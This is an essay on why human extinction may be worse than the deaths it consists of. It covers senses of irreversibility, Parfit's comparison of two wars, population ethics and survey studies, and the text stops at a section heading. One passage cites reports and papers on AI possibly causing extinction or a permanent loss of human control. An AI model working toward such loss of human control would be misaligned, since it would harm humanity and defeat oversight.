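# Why extinction is treated as worse than the deaths it consists of, and what that means for catastrophic AI risk

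## What does it mean to say that extinction is irreversible?

A species goes extinct when all its members die and leave no descendants. Many people think extinction is worse than the deaths it consists of. Legislatures protect the last few hundred animals of a rare species more strictly than a few hundred of a common one. International law treats genocide as a separate crime from the murder of the group's members, and many philosophers hold that the end of humanity would be worse than eight billion deaths considered individually. The usual reason is that extinction is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it once it has happened.

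Irreversibility alone cannot explain why extinction would be worse than the sum of the deaths it consists of, because every death is irreversible. If everyone died, there would be eight billion losses, each as final as a single death in a car crash. Either something else that nobody can restore also ends with the last person, or the common belief that extinction is worse is mistaken.

### Members and the kind they belong to

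The obvious candidate for that something else is the kind itself. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, gives the dodo as the plain biological case, where the species ended when the last dodo died. The dodos alive on Mauritius in 1600 would all be dead today whatever sailors had done, but if they had gone on breeding, their descendants would be living there now. The sign of extinction is therefore that there are no dodos at all, not that those particular birds are gone.

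The same holds for people. In 120 years almost everybody now alive will be dead, which is about as many deaths as if a catastrophe killed everyone this afternoon. Those deaths will be spread out and most will follow longer lives, so each will be less terrible. But births will also have continued, so there will still be human beings. Finneron-Burns finds this idea in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, where humanity would remain the same thing even if every person had been replaced. She compares humanity to a forest, which lasts as long as new trees replace the ones that die, without anyone having to plant more forests. A kind depends on having members, but not on any particular member.

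None of this settles whether a species matters apart from its members. Someone can agree that the dodo came to an end as a species and still deny that anything of value was lost beyond the lives of the birds.

### Three senses of "irreversible"

Environmental law has long used the word "irreversible". The 1992 Rio Declaration tells governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" not to delay cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to disclose any irreversible commitment of resources in a project they propose. But in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) found the idea poorly defined and distinguished three things people may mean by it.

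People who call extinction irreversible may mean that its permanence makes the loss more serious. In this sense, an effect is irreversible when returning to the earlier state is impossible, or extremely difficult on the timescale that matters. Irreversibility is then a matter of degree. A cleared forest can often grow back if somebody pays enough and waits long enough, and the case for precaution is stronger when the repair is more expensive. Air pollution that kills 200 people a year is worse than air pollution that makes 200 people ill, partly because people who are ill can recover.

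On this reading, Sunstein warns, any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, because time runs in one direction. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he can't get the afternoon back. A government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, but it can never use the land differently that May. People who worry about irreversible damage to nature mean a large, lasting change for the worse. Permanence alone is not enough. A wisdom tooth does not grow back once it is removed, but nobody proposes special precautions to protect wisdom teeth. The same goes for the loss of a tiny forest with no wildlife in it, or a permanent change in the world's temperature too slight to hurt anyone.

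A workable definition is that a loss is irreversible when no later action could restore the thing at any realistic cost. It still leaves the speaker to say which thing. The afternoon is beyond recovery but the chance to play tennis is not. In the same way one can describe the end of the dodo as the death of some birds, in which case it was as irreversible as the death of any chicken, or as the end of there being dodos. (Some biologists hope to recreate vanished species from preserved genetic material, so for animals even the second description may leave a little room for doubt. After human extinction there would be no biologists to try.)

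Reading irreversibility as seriousness does not solve the puzzle on its own. People who mourn a death already take for granted that the dead person will not come back, so the full badness of each death already includes its permanence. Adding permanence again when the last member dies would count it twice, unless there is some further loss that it makes worse.

Second, people may mean that a choice is no longer available. This sense comes from economics, where option value is the value of keeping a choice open while one learns more. Sunstein gives several examples. An investor buys land with gold under it, although mining would lose money now, because extraction may get cheaper. A couple may go to great lengths to stay able to have another child without being sure that they want one. Some people would pay to preserve a wild area so that they could visit it one day, and they would lose something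 if it were destroyed, even if they never made the trip. When officials do not know how bad a permanent loss would be, it makes sense for them to pay something to avoid it for the time being. How much they should pay depends partly on the precautions, which may also be irreversible.

The loss of an option, unlike seriousness, distinguishes the death of the last member of a kind from earlier deaths. Killing one dodo out of thousands left later generations free to decide what dodos were worth to them, but killing the last breeding pair took that decision away. This idea is harder to apply to humans, because an option is valuable to whoever might later use it. After dodos went extinct, there were still people to study them, regret their loss or not care. After human extinction, nobody would be left to use the option or miss it, so anyone who applies the idea to humanity has to explain for whom,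 or from what standpoint, losing the option is bad.

In the remaining sense, a loss is irreversible because the thing lost was unique and has no equivalent. Sunstein draws on environmental ethics for this sense. He argues that when people call the loss of tigers or elephants irreversible, they mean that the species is incommensurable with money, or not measurable on the same scale, and not just that compensation would be expensive. On this view, an artificial watercourse would not replace a wild river, even if it carried the same water, because people valued the river partly for its origin and history.

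Sunstein is careful to say that a species can lack any substitute without having infinite value. People trade such goods against others all the time. They pay only so much to protect an endangered animal, and they take some precautions for their children but not every possible one. He also admits that this sense of irreversibility yields no rule for how much to spend. It concerns how to think about the loss and why it should not be treated as an ordinary one.

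Sunstein's own examples of goods without an equivalent include children, friendships and beaches. For many purposes a zoo that loses a tiger can get another, but nothing could replace tigers as a species, so uniqueness seems to distinguish an animal species from its members fairly well. It distinguishes humanity from individual people much less well, because no parent thinks a second child makes up for the loss of the first. If every person is already irreplaceable, the fact that humanity is irreplaceable does not by itself show that its end is worse than the deaths. One would have to add that humanity is a further irreplaceable thing, with a value beyond that of the people in it.

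Sunstein defends only two meanings of "irreversible" as distinctive, the loss of an option and the loss of something unique. He considers seriousness important but less interesting, because if permanence matters only by making harms bigger, a special rule for irreversible harms is just part of a general rule for very large ones. He thinks the option sense fits climate change best and the uniqueness sense fits the extinction of species. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2010), a later version of the argument, also applies these two ideas to medicine and public health, including the overuse of antibiotics.

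### Extinction, near-extinction and existential catastrophe

The definition of extinction at the start includes the words "with no descendants" because *Homo sapiens* could disappear by slowly evolving into something else, as earlier species did. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that this would be no cause for concern in itself. She adds that humanity will certainly end at some time, if only because the universe will run down, so the worry is about an early end. "Descendants" here means biological offspring. Philosophers disagree about whether intelligent machines could continue humanity. Greaves thinks it need not be a catastrophe if intelligent, sentient machines took over, whereas Finneron-Burns holds that humanity would have ended.

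Near-extinction is a catastrophe that kills most members of a species but leaves enough for it to recover. Finneron-Burns imagines a disaster that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. This is not extinction, because people are still alive, but it is not near-extinction either, because the population will not recover. Finneron-Burns doubts that anyone who worries about extinction would be comforted to learn that a few happy people had survived.

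That case is one kind of existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom probably brought "existential risk" into use in this wider sense in a 2002 paper. Most writers have followed him. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found only one author who restricts the term to extinction. Greaves gives examples of existential catastrophes other than extinction. A war or pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever arising again. An oppressive regime might use new technology to take control of the whole world and never lose it. Near-extinction is not an existential catastrophe if the survivors recover, however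 many people it kills.

The term applies only to permanent outcomes, and permanence is hard to observe. Greaves notes that someone living just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not know that it would last. If it collapsed after thirty years, it would turn out to have been a terrible but finite harm. A collapsed civilisation might likewise revive after a thousand years. Calling either outcome "irreversible" is therefore a forecast. Human extinction is different because, once the last person has died, no later human action could prove the forecast wrong.

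Advanced AI has brought these distinctions into public argument. In September 2026 a Scripps News report, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), said that people in the industry think AI could kill all humans within the decade. That same month an AFP article, *Doomsday tech* (Geo News, 2026), linked such warnings to doubts about whether governments were regulating fast enough. In an NDTV interview, *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the heads of the main AI companies put the chance of extinction at 10 to 50 per cent if they succeed in building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. These are opinions, second-hand in Russell's case, and the evidence for them is a separate question. The specialist literature now also classifies AI disasters by permanence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*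 (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse and from a permanent loss of human influence over the future, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reserves its most serious category for outcomes that nobody could ever reverse.

### Three views of what extinction takes away

People who agree on all these definitions can still disagree about how bad extinction would be, and their answers fall into three groups.

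- The equivalence view is that extinction is bad only because of what the people who die suffer and lose.
- The further-loss view is that extinction is bad also because of something lost beyond the harm to those who die.
- The pro-extinction view is that a world without humans would be better, whatever one says of the ways of getting there.

Let D be the harm to the people who die, and let L be whatever else the world loses when there are no more humans, so that the total harm of extinction is D + L. L is zero on the equivalence view and positive on the further-loss view. Defenders of the further-loss view disagree about what L includes, which might be the happiness of people who would have lived later or the value of humanity for its own sake. L is negative on the pro-extinction view, which counts the absence of humans as a gain. D is unchanged, so someone can hold that view and still condemn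 every killing. Adding D and L is only a device, and a person who thinks humanity is incommensurable with other goods will object to putting D and L on one scale.

Greaves traces the disagreement to a few deeper ones. If the goodness of the world is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, an early extinction is an enormous loss. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for some particular person, it is much less clear how bad extinction is, since people who never exist are not there to be worse off. Theories that give far more weight to relieving suffering than to increasing happiness may not count extinction as bad, and some writers think the world would be better without humans because they do so much harm to other animals.

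Suppose everyone became infertile tomorrow, painlessly, and the people now alive lived long and contented lives. D would be close to zero, and the verdict would depend almost entirely on the size and sign of L. In a war that killed everybody, D would be immense, and people who hold any of the three views could condemn the war without discovering that they disagree. To reveal the disagreement, one has to hold D nearly fixed and vary only whether anyone is left.

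## Is killing everyone much worse than killing nearly everyone?

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared two wars that kill almost the same number of people, only one of which leaves anybody alive. Coghlan, in *What’s The Worst That Could Happen?*, quotes the passage, which lists three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive.
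3. A nuclear war that kills everybody.

Nobody disputes the order, and Parfit asked which of the two steps down is bigger. He expected most people to choose the step from peace to the 99% war, but he thought the step from the 99% war to extinction was "very much greater". His answer is a strong form of the further-loss view. On the equivalence view, killing the survivors of the 99% war would add little harm.

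According to Coghlan, Parfit was thinking mainly of the progress people might still make in ethics, a subject he believed had hardly begun. Reasons of that kind do not depend on anyone's future welfare. Many later writers have relied on a separate, simpler argument, based on how many people would otherwise have lived.

### Counting future lives

In a world of 8 billion people, a war that kills 99% of them causes 7.92 billion deaths and leaves 80 million survivors. A war that causes extinction kills those 80 million too. If only deaths count, the difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times as large as the difference between that war and extinction.

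Now suppose that humanity would otherwise have lasted another million years, with 10 billion people born each century. Over those 10,000 centuries, 100 trillion people would have been born. If the survivors of the 99% war would rebuild and have that same future, killing them too would add 80 million deaths and prevent those 100 trillion births. Together, that is about 12,600 times the number of people the 99% war killed.

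These inputs can be far off without changing the ranking. If a life that never begins counts as much as a death, a future of only 78 years would make the two steps equal. With a future of a million years, the 99% war would be the larger step only if each missing life counted as less than about a 13,000th of a death. A million years is also modest for this literature. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites an estimate, which Nick Bostrom considers conservative, of at least 10^16 future lives, a hundred times as many as in the million-year future.

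A post on the blog Cold Takes applies numbers of that size to someone deciding how to help others. If very successful, this person might prevent 10,000 untimely deaths among people alive today. If they instead lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 100 million, they would help about 100 million people, nearly all of them not yet born.

All of this assumes that the survivors of the 99% war recover, and they might not. Let *r* be the probability that they do, and let *F* be the 100 trillion later lives. Counting every death and every missing life as one, the expected losses are:

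- from peace to the 99% war, 7.92 billion + (1 − *r*)*F*
- from the 99% war to extinction, 80 million + *rF*

The two are equal when *r* is a hair above one half. If recovery has a 90% chance, the step to extinction costs about 90 trillion lives and the step to the 99% war about 10 trillion, so Parfit is right by nine to one. If recovery has a 20% chance, he is wrong by four to one. His ranking therefore requires that recovery be more likely than not, and "very much greater" requires that it be very likely. (*F* itself is smaller if later dangers would probably have ended humanity soon anyway.)

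A low chance of recovery makes the 99% war nearly as bad as extinction, because the war would probably deprive humanity of its future too. The difference between peace and extinction is still 8 billion deaths and the loss of *F*.

Someone could still object that if a war violent enough to kill everyone had gone slightly differently, it would have left a few survivors who starved the following winter, so very little seems to be lost through extinction on the day of the war. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, answers with an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a young woman absent-mindedly steps off the kerb and is killed by a bus. It would plainly be wrong to say that she lost only a few weeks of life because, had the crash not killed her outright, she would have died of her injuries a few weeks later. McMahan advises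 imagining that the accident never happened, and Mogensen proposes doing the same with whatever causes extinction.

The arithmetic is persuasive only to someone who accepts three premises about *F*: that lives that have not begun count, that they would be good on balance, and that something can be lost when a good life never begins. Without the third premise, nobody has harmed the 100 trillion people who never live.

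### People who will never exist

On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for some particular person. People who hold this view can still care a great deal about future generations, provided that those generations will exist. For example, burying nuclear waste in containers that leak after 300 years is bad for whoever lives nearby at the time. But after extinction there is nobody for whom the outcome could be worse, so on this view *F* drops out of the sum and the two wars differ only by 80 million deaths.

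Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar conclusion. She considers four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to people now alive, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist, who thinks an act is wrong when one cannot justify it to each person it affects, could accept only the last two. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute this. They trace her conclusion, and a similar one by the philosopher Johann Frick, to an assumption she and Frick both make about merely possible people.

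The person-affecting view has difficulty with choices that determine who is born. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, describes a woman whose condition will leave any child she conceives now with almost no sense of smell. If she first took a medicine for six weeks, her child would have a normal sense of smell. She and her partner are impatient and conceive at once. Their child has not lost anything, because if they had waited, a different child would have been born. Most people still think the couple should have waited. If they are right, one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone, which is the impersonal view.

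This helps Parfit less than it may seem to, because the couple will have a child either way and are only choosing which one. Someone can think there is a reason to have the happier of two possible children but no reason to have a child rather than none.

Most people seem to think this way. McMahan states the common view as two claims, which philosophers call the procreation asymmetry. The first is that there is a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would not be worth living. The second is that there is no moral reason to create a person just because their life would be worth living. If both claims are true, nobody has a moral reason to create 100 trillion future people just because they would be happy.

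Some philosophers have thought the asymmetry has a far worse consequence, that humanity should stop having children. Among billions of future people, a few are bound to be miserable. If their misery counts against creating them and the happiness of the others counts for nothing, it would be wrong to create future generations. Mogensen finds this argument in the work of Nils Holtug but thinks it fails, and he explains why with three small populations. The numbers are levels of lifetime welfare, and a life above zero is worth living.

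| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| Modest | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 5 | −1 | 5 |

By the asymmetry, Modest is not worse than Small, because it differs only by adding two lives worth living. Mixed contains the same people as Modest and is plausibly better, since Csaba gains 4 while Beom-seok loses 2. If Mixed were worse than Small, then Modest, which is worse than Mixed, would also be worse than Small, contradicting the asymmetry. So Mixed is not worse than Small, even though it includes a life that is not worth living. The economist and philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", since adding good lives can cancel out something bad.

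It can also cancel out something good. Suppose Afryea could live alone at level 5, live at level 6 alongside Beom-seok at level 1, or share the world with him at level 5 each. The equal world is better than the unequal one, because the same two people have more in total and share it equally. But the equal world is not better than Afryea living alone at level 5, since it only adds a life worth living. So the unequal world cannot be better than Afryea living alone, even though she is better off in it and Beom-seok's life is worth living.

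Mogensen concludes that someone who accepts the asymmetry need not welcome extinction, but will struggle to say that survival is better, even if they can name some other good that comes with survival. Calling survival and extinction equally good does not easily solve the problem. If adding Beom-seok at level 5 left the world exactly as good as before, and so did adding him at level 6, then the world would be equally good whichever life he had, even though the life at level 6 is better for him.

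### Whether the future would be good

Parfit later became less certain. At the end of the last book he published in his lifetime, in 2011, he asked whether human history as a whole will have been worth the suffering in it. Mogensen describes the discussion as brief and inconclusive. Parfit leaned towards yes and wrote that our descendants "might" make the future very good, which Mogensen notes is much weaker than saying that they will. Toby Ord similarly says that his hopes for humanity are about its potential and are not a prophecy.

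Others are confident that the balance is negative. David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, and that it would be better if there were no more people and no more conscious life of any kind. Todd May takes the possibility seriously because of what people do to other animals, and will probably do more of. R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that anyone who thinks no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering ought to approve of a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly. Mogensen notes that human extinction would leave most other animals alive and able to suffer, so Smart's argument is really for ending all creatures that can suffer, not just humans.

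The size of *F* makes Parfit's argument powerful, but it also makes the argument sensitive to these doubts. As a crude illustration, suppose that future lives will be good on average, each worth +1, with probability *p*, and otherwise equally bad on average, each worth −1. The expected value of the future is then (2*p* − 1)*F*. At *p* = 0.51, that is equivalent to 2 trillion good lives, about 250 times the death toll of the 99% war. At *p* = 0.49, it is minus 2 trillion, and extinction looks better than survival. No one can forecast the next million years to within two percentage points. This need not worry someone who is moderately optimistic, but it leaves anyone close to undecided about the future without a stable answer to Parfit's question.

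### Is a life that never begins a loss?

McMahan is one of the main defenders of the remaining premise. In an abstract for the lecture *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation* (McMahan 2025), he starts from the belief that extinction would be among the worst things that could realistically happen, and asks what could explain it. He thinks part of the explanation is that extinction would frustrate the interests of people alive at the time, and perhaps of people in the past, but that the main explanation must be that a vast number of very good lives would never be lived. If so, the fact that people's lives would be good for them must be a moral reason to create them. McMahan therefore argues against the asymmetry, which denies that there is such a reason.

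One test case comes from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. Everyone alive can take a pill that makes them as well off as possible but also infertile. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) assigns levels of well-being to the case. If people refuse the pill, they live at level 8 and a great many later people live at level 10. If everyone takes it, they live at level 10 and nobody comes after them. The pill is good for everyone who exists, so if taking it makes the world worse, the reason must involve the people who never come to exist.

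One difficulty is that never existing does not seem to be worse for anyone, since there is no one for it to be worse for. In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, McMahan (2012) replies that something can be good for a person without making them better off than they would otherwise have been. On this view, creating a person whose life will go well is good for them. The case of a miserable life supports him. A life of nothing but agony would be bad for a child, and this counts against creating the child, even though the child would not otherwise have been better off.

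Roberts agrees that merely possible people have moral status and matter for their own sakes, and that a happy person benefits from existing. But she does not think these points together make extinction bad. McMahan also has to show that a loss counts against a world even if the person who bears it never exists there. Roberts suggests instead that a loss counts against a world only if the person who suffers it exists there at some time, which she calls the loss distinction thesis. If a car hits a child, the child's loss counts against the world in which it happens. If two people decide not to have a child who would have been happy, that child also misses out, but the loss does not count against that world because the child never exists in it.

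Roberts can use her rule to answer McMahan's argument from parity, which is that if a possible child's misery counts against creating it, a possible child's happiness should count in favour. On her account, the miserable child's loss occurs in a world where that child exists, while the happy child misses out only in a world where it is never created. She concludes that, other things equal, extinction is neither better nor worse than survival. This is close to a slogan of the philosopher Jan Narveson, who was in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Roberts adds that creating someone is neutral only if no available alternative would have made that same person better off. Without this restriction, she would have to treat a life at wellbeing level 5 as no worse than the same life at level 6.

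McMahan's other main argument concerns a distant planet that we could fill with people. It is statistically certain that most would have good lives and a much smaller number bad ones. If the good lives count for nothing, the bad ones make settling the planet wrong. McMahan finds this conclusion incredible, and Roberts agrees that settling the planet must be permissible. She explains why without letting one person's happiness make up for another's misery. Before anyone is born, each possible settler has a large chance of a good life and a small chance of a bad one. A parent may accept odds like these for an existing child who would otherwise have a life at level zero, and would not have acted wrongly even if the child ended up with a bad life.

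Roberts still holds that the settled planet would be a worse outcome than the empty one, because the misery of the unlucky settlers counts against it and nothing counts in its favor. If the same is true of our own future, which will contain some miserable lives whatever anyone does, then survival is permissible but, other things equal, worse than extinction. This is close to the conclusion Holtug derived from the asymmetry, so people who reject the asymmetry because of that conclusion will not find Roberts's version much easier to accept.

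The alternative also has troubling implications. Roberts imagines holding a bobcat kitten that will have a miserable existence unless she rescues it. She doubts that bringing twenty, thirty or even forty happy kittens into existence would make up for abandoning it. Parfit's arithmetic implies that some number would be enough, because it weighs missing lives against deaths on one scale. Roberts also worries that if we believe extinction is the worst outcome, we could be permitted to make everyone now alive or yet to be born much worse off for a tiny chance that humanity survives forever.

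McMahan admits, in a paper Roberts quotes, that his position faces an uncomfortable dilemma. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, extinction is less bad than many people believe, but if it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of them would accept.

The weak option may be easier to accept than he suggests, if weak reasons add up. Suppose that creating a good life matters only a thousandth as much as saving one. A couple's preference not to have another child could then easily outweigh the reason to have one. But the 100 trillion missing lives would still matter as much as 100 billion deaths, more than twelve times the toll of the 99% war. Roberts would reject this sum because she thinks no number of absent lives can outweigh the losses of people who exist. The dispute is therefore partly about whether very small considerations can add up to a very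 large one, which can't be settled by considering Glover's pill.

The Center for Reducing Suffering objects to arguments like McMahan's, which use the badness of extinction as evidence that creating happy lives is valuable. When people imagine extinction, they also imagine other bad things, such as existing people not getting what they want, and their horror may be a response to those. Glover's pill example excludes these by stipulation, but Roberts finds it hard to imagine a world in which nobody minds having no children or being the last generation.

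### How the public answers Parfit's question

Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him, and for decades no one checked. Schubert makes this point in the Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), where he describes the experiments he ran with Caviola and Faber. They worked with members of the British and American public and with students at Oxford. (Their abstract gives a total of 2,507 participants, though the counts for the individual studies of these groups come to 2,485.)

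In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. The better respondents expected the future to be, the worse they considered extinction. Asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, they gave an average answer of 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, a little above the midpoint, so they were about as divided as the philosophers.

Schubert and his colleagues tested Parfit's comparison on 1,251 Britons in their main experiment, then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans and, in a shorter form, with 196 students. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. The researchers replaced Parfit's "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations, left out his nuclear war because the kind of catastrophe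 did not matter, and lowered his 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. In a world of 8 billion people, the 80% catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion, and extinction would kill 1.6 billion more.

Each participant saw one of five versions. Those who put the outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater. Schubert and colleagues count a person as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% and 100%.

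- The plain version gave only the three outcomes.
- In the animal version, the catastrophe killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- In the sterilisation version, it left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children and killed nobody.
- The reminder version added a short text asking people to consider the long-term consequences. It said that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and go on to a long future, and that after extinction there would be none.
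- In the utopia version, humanity went on to a very long future, better than today in every way, unless everyone died. After the 80% catastrophe it first recovered to its original size.

The researchers also gave the plain and utopia versions to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
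|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Animal | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was correct. In the plain version, a clear majority of the public and of the students judged the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction to be the greater one. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on the immediate deaths because they feel for the victims, and that they do not think about the long term unless something prompts them to.

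The evidence for the explanation about victims is mixed. If it is right, more people should find extinction uniquely bad when nobody dies. That happened in Britain, but in America the rise from 19% to 29% in the sterilisation version was not statistically significant. Sterilising most of humanity also gravely harms the people sterilised, so this version does not isolate the loss of the future. The share rose in both countries when the question was about zebras, but people may value zebras mainly as a species and care little about individual ones, in which case their answers are weak evidence of how they regard humans.

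Describing the future has a much larger effect, but it is less clear which part of the description produced it. The utopia text said that the survivors would recover, described a wonderful future, and mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The plain version said nothing about recovery. By the calculation given earlier, someone who cares about future lives exactly as Parfit did, but thinks survivors of the 80% catastrophe would probably never rebuild, should choose the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction as the greater one. So we can't assume that all of the 77% of Britons who chose it in the plain version hold the equivalence view, because some may have doubted that the survivors would recover.

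The shares also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in another order. In the plain version this was 17% of the Britons but about a third of the students, which makes the student figure harder to compare with the others. The people devoted to reducing existential risk were few, and the researchers recruited them through a newsletter and social media groups for people with that interest. Their answers confirm that people's views on this question are connected with how they choose to spend their time, but cannot show whether the belief led to the work or the reverse.

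Across the British and American samples, people were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad if they did better on a short test of reflective thinking, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Schubert and colleagues take this as a hint that careful thought leads towards Parfit's answer. The evidence is weak, since reflective people may differ from others in many ways, and even strong evidence of this kind would not make the answer true.

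Public opinion can't settle which step is worse, and Parfit kept his view even though he expected most people to disagree. The results matter more to an argument like McMahan's, which starts from a conviction about extinction and looks for what would justify it. Most people think extinction would be bad, but until someone describes the future to them, most don't seem to think it would be far worse than a catastrophe that leaves a fifth of humanity alive.

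*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024), since published as *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), reports five later studies of how much priority people give to preventing extinction, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants thought society should devote far more resources to preventing extinction than it does now. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but participants said the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention became the very highest priority. Someone who accepted Parfit's arithmetic would set a far lower threshold. Arguments did little to change participants' minds about how important the issue was, whereas in the earlier experiments a paragraph about the future changed many answers. The two findings are compatible, since a person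 can come to think extinction uniquely bad and still want the government to fund hospitals first.

The same four researchers have also asked whether people want humanity to continue for reasons other than the happiness of future people. In a first study, described in the poster *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, people preferred a longer future with fewer people alive at a time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter, more populous one. The researchers interpret this as a wish for humanity itself to continue.

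## Is human extinction bad if future lives are left out of the count?

People who prefer a long, thinly populated future to a short, crowded one seem to want something besides a large number of happy lives. The easiest way to find out whether there is anything else to want is to imagine an extinction without victims. Suppose everyone freely decides to have no children after next year. The people now alive keep their health and comforts, the youngest arrange good care for their old age, and the last person dies in her sleep in about 2140.

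Nobody in this story dies early. If we also leave out the happiness that later people would have had, anything still bad about the extinction must have some other explanation.

To test whether permanence matters, suppose instead that an automatic vault of frozen embryos opens a thousand years after the last death, and people live on Earth again. Strictly speaking, humanity never went extinct, because the embryos survived. But if a thousand empty years would be just as bad as a permanently empty world, irreversibility is not what makes extinction bad.

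### Conserving what exists

One reason to regret the peaceful ending is that humanity is valuable and we already have it. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. For example, a landscape gardener might offer to fell a village's 900-year-old yew and plant three finer trees. Some villagers might value the yew as the particular tree it is, and others because their grandparents married under it. Cohen thinks both attitudes are reasonable, although the three new trees would contain more value. He admits that this bias means giving up some value, in a line quoted by the blog post *Question of Conservatism* (2008): "conservatives sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value."

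In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield considers extending this attitude to languages, cultural practices and the human species itself. He reads Cohen as asking people to prevent the destruction of valuable things, not only to avoid destroying them, so the attitude could apply even to the peaceful ending, in which nobody destroys anything.

The objection in the blog post is that Cohen has turned a bias into a principle. Nobody wants to exchange their friends for strangers they would get on with even better, but this may only show that attachment distorts our preferences, even if we can be glad that it does. The objection is weaker in the case of extinction than in the case of the villagers. Cohen's view is unusual in refusing to replace something valuable with something better, but in the peaceful ending nothing replaces humanity. That is a loss even for someone who cares only about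 how much value there is, provided that humanity has value apart from the happiness of its members. Conservatism does not prove that humanity has such value. It would matter more if someone proposed to replace humanity with something better, such as machines.

The answer also depends on what deserves conserving. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) argue in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* that Cohen's view gives no sweeping reason to reject the technological enhancement of people, and may even favour enhancements that preserve valuable human features. Someone who wants to conserve those features could accept large changes to the species, but not the peaceful ending, because the features would disappear along with everyone who has them.

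Losing a particular thing, such as the yew, is always permanent, because a seedling of the same kind is only a replacement. But practices can survive an interruption, as Hebrew did when it regained native speakers after many centuries without any. A conservative could regard the thousand-year gap as much less bad than permanent extinction if the new people learned the old languages and took up the old music. If they had to invent everything from scratch, most of what the conservative cared about would still be lost.

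### Humanity as something valuable for its own sake

The philosopher Johann Frick makes the missing claim about value directly, in an argument that Fanciullo (2024) summarises in *Why prevent human extinction?*. Frick argues that humanity, like natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. Anyone who responds properly to something with final value, he thinks, will be disposed to preserve it. But he thinks the reason people have is to keep humanity going in a flourishing state, and that wretched future lives could outweigh or cancel that reason.

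On this account the peaceful ending is a real loss, although there is no victim. A similar case is the Shakers, a celibate Christian sect in the United States that once numbered several thousand and has dwindled to a handful. Many people would be sorry to see the Shakers disappear, with their music and their way of living together, but nobody thinks an individual Shaker has done wrong by not having children. On Frick's view, the same kind of regret is appropriate for humanity as a whole. It is less clear whether his view also makes anyone's choice wrong, since people may be free to let a valuable thing end if keeping it going would take over their lives.

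Frick needs humanity to be something that can have value apart from the people in it, and Finneron-Burns observes that it is hard to say what that something is. If "humanity" only means all the people alive, its final value is hard to tell apart from theirs. Writers often build their reasons for valuing humanity into their definition of it, and they also talk as if it were a corporate body, independent of its parts. At the end of his paper, Frick asks what the survival of humanity consists in, but he leaves the question open.

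Handfield tests whether the survival of a species adds any value by imagining two complete histories of humanity. In one, about as many people are alive at a time as live in New York. In the other, which lasts far longer, the number is closer to the population of Swindon, a much smaller English town. Every life in one history has an exact, equally good counterpart in the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history. The people in Caviola's survey apparently would prefer it, so his judgment can't be treated as obvious. But Frick's supporters still need to answer him, because humanity will end eventually. If lasting longer adds nothing to humanity's final value, it is hard to see why an early end should be worse than a late one.

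Permanence matters a good deal on Frick's view. A painting sealed in a cellar for a thousand years keeps its value, though nobody can see it. Humanity in the embryo vault is similar, if one accepts that humanity still exists there in some form, and someone who cares about its survival would be relieved to hear of the vault.

### Work that needs successors

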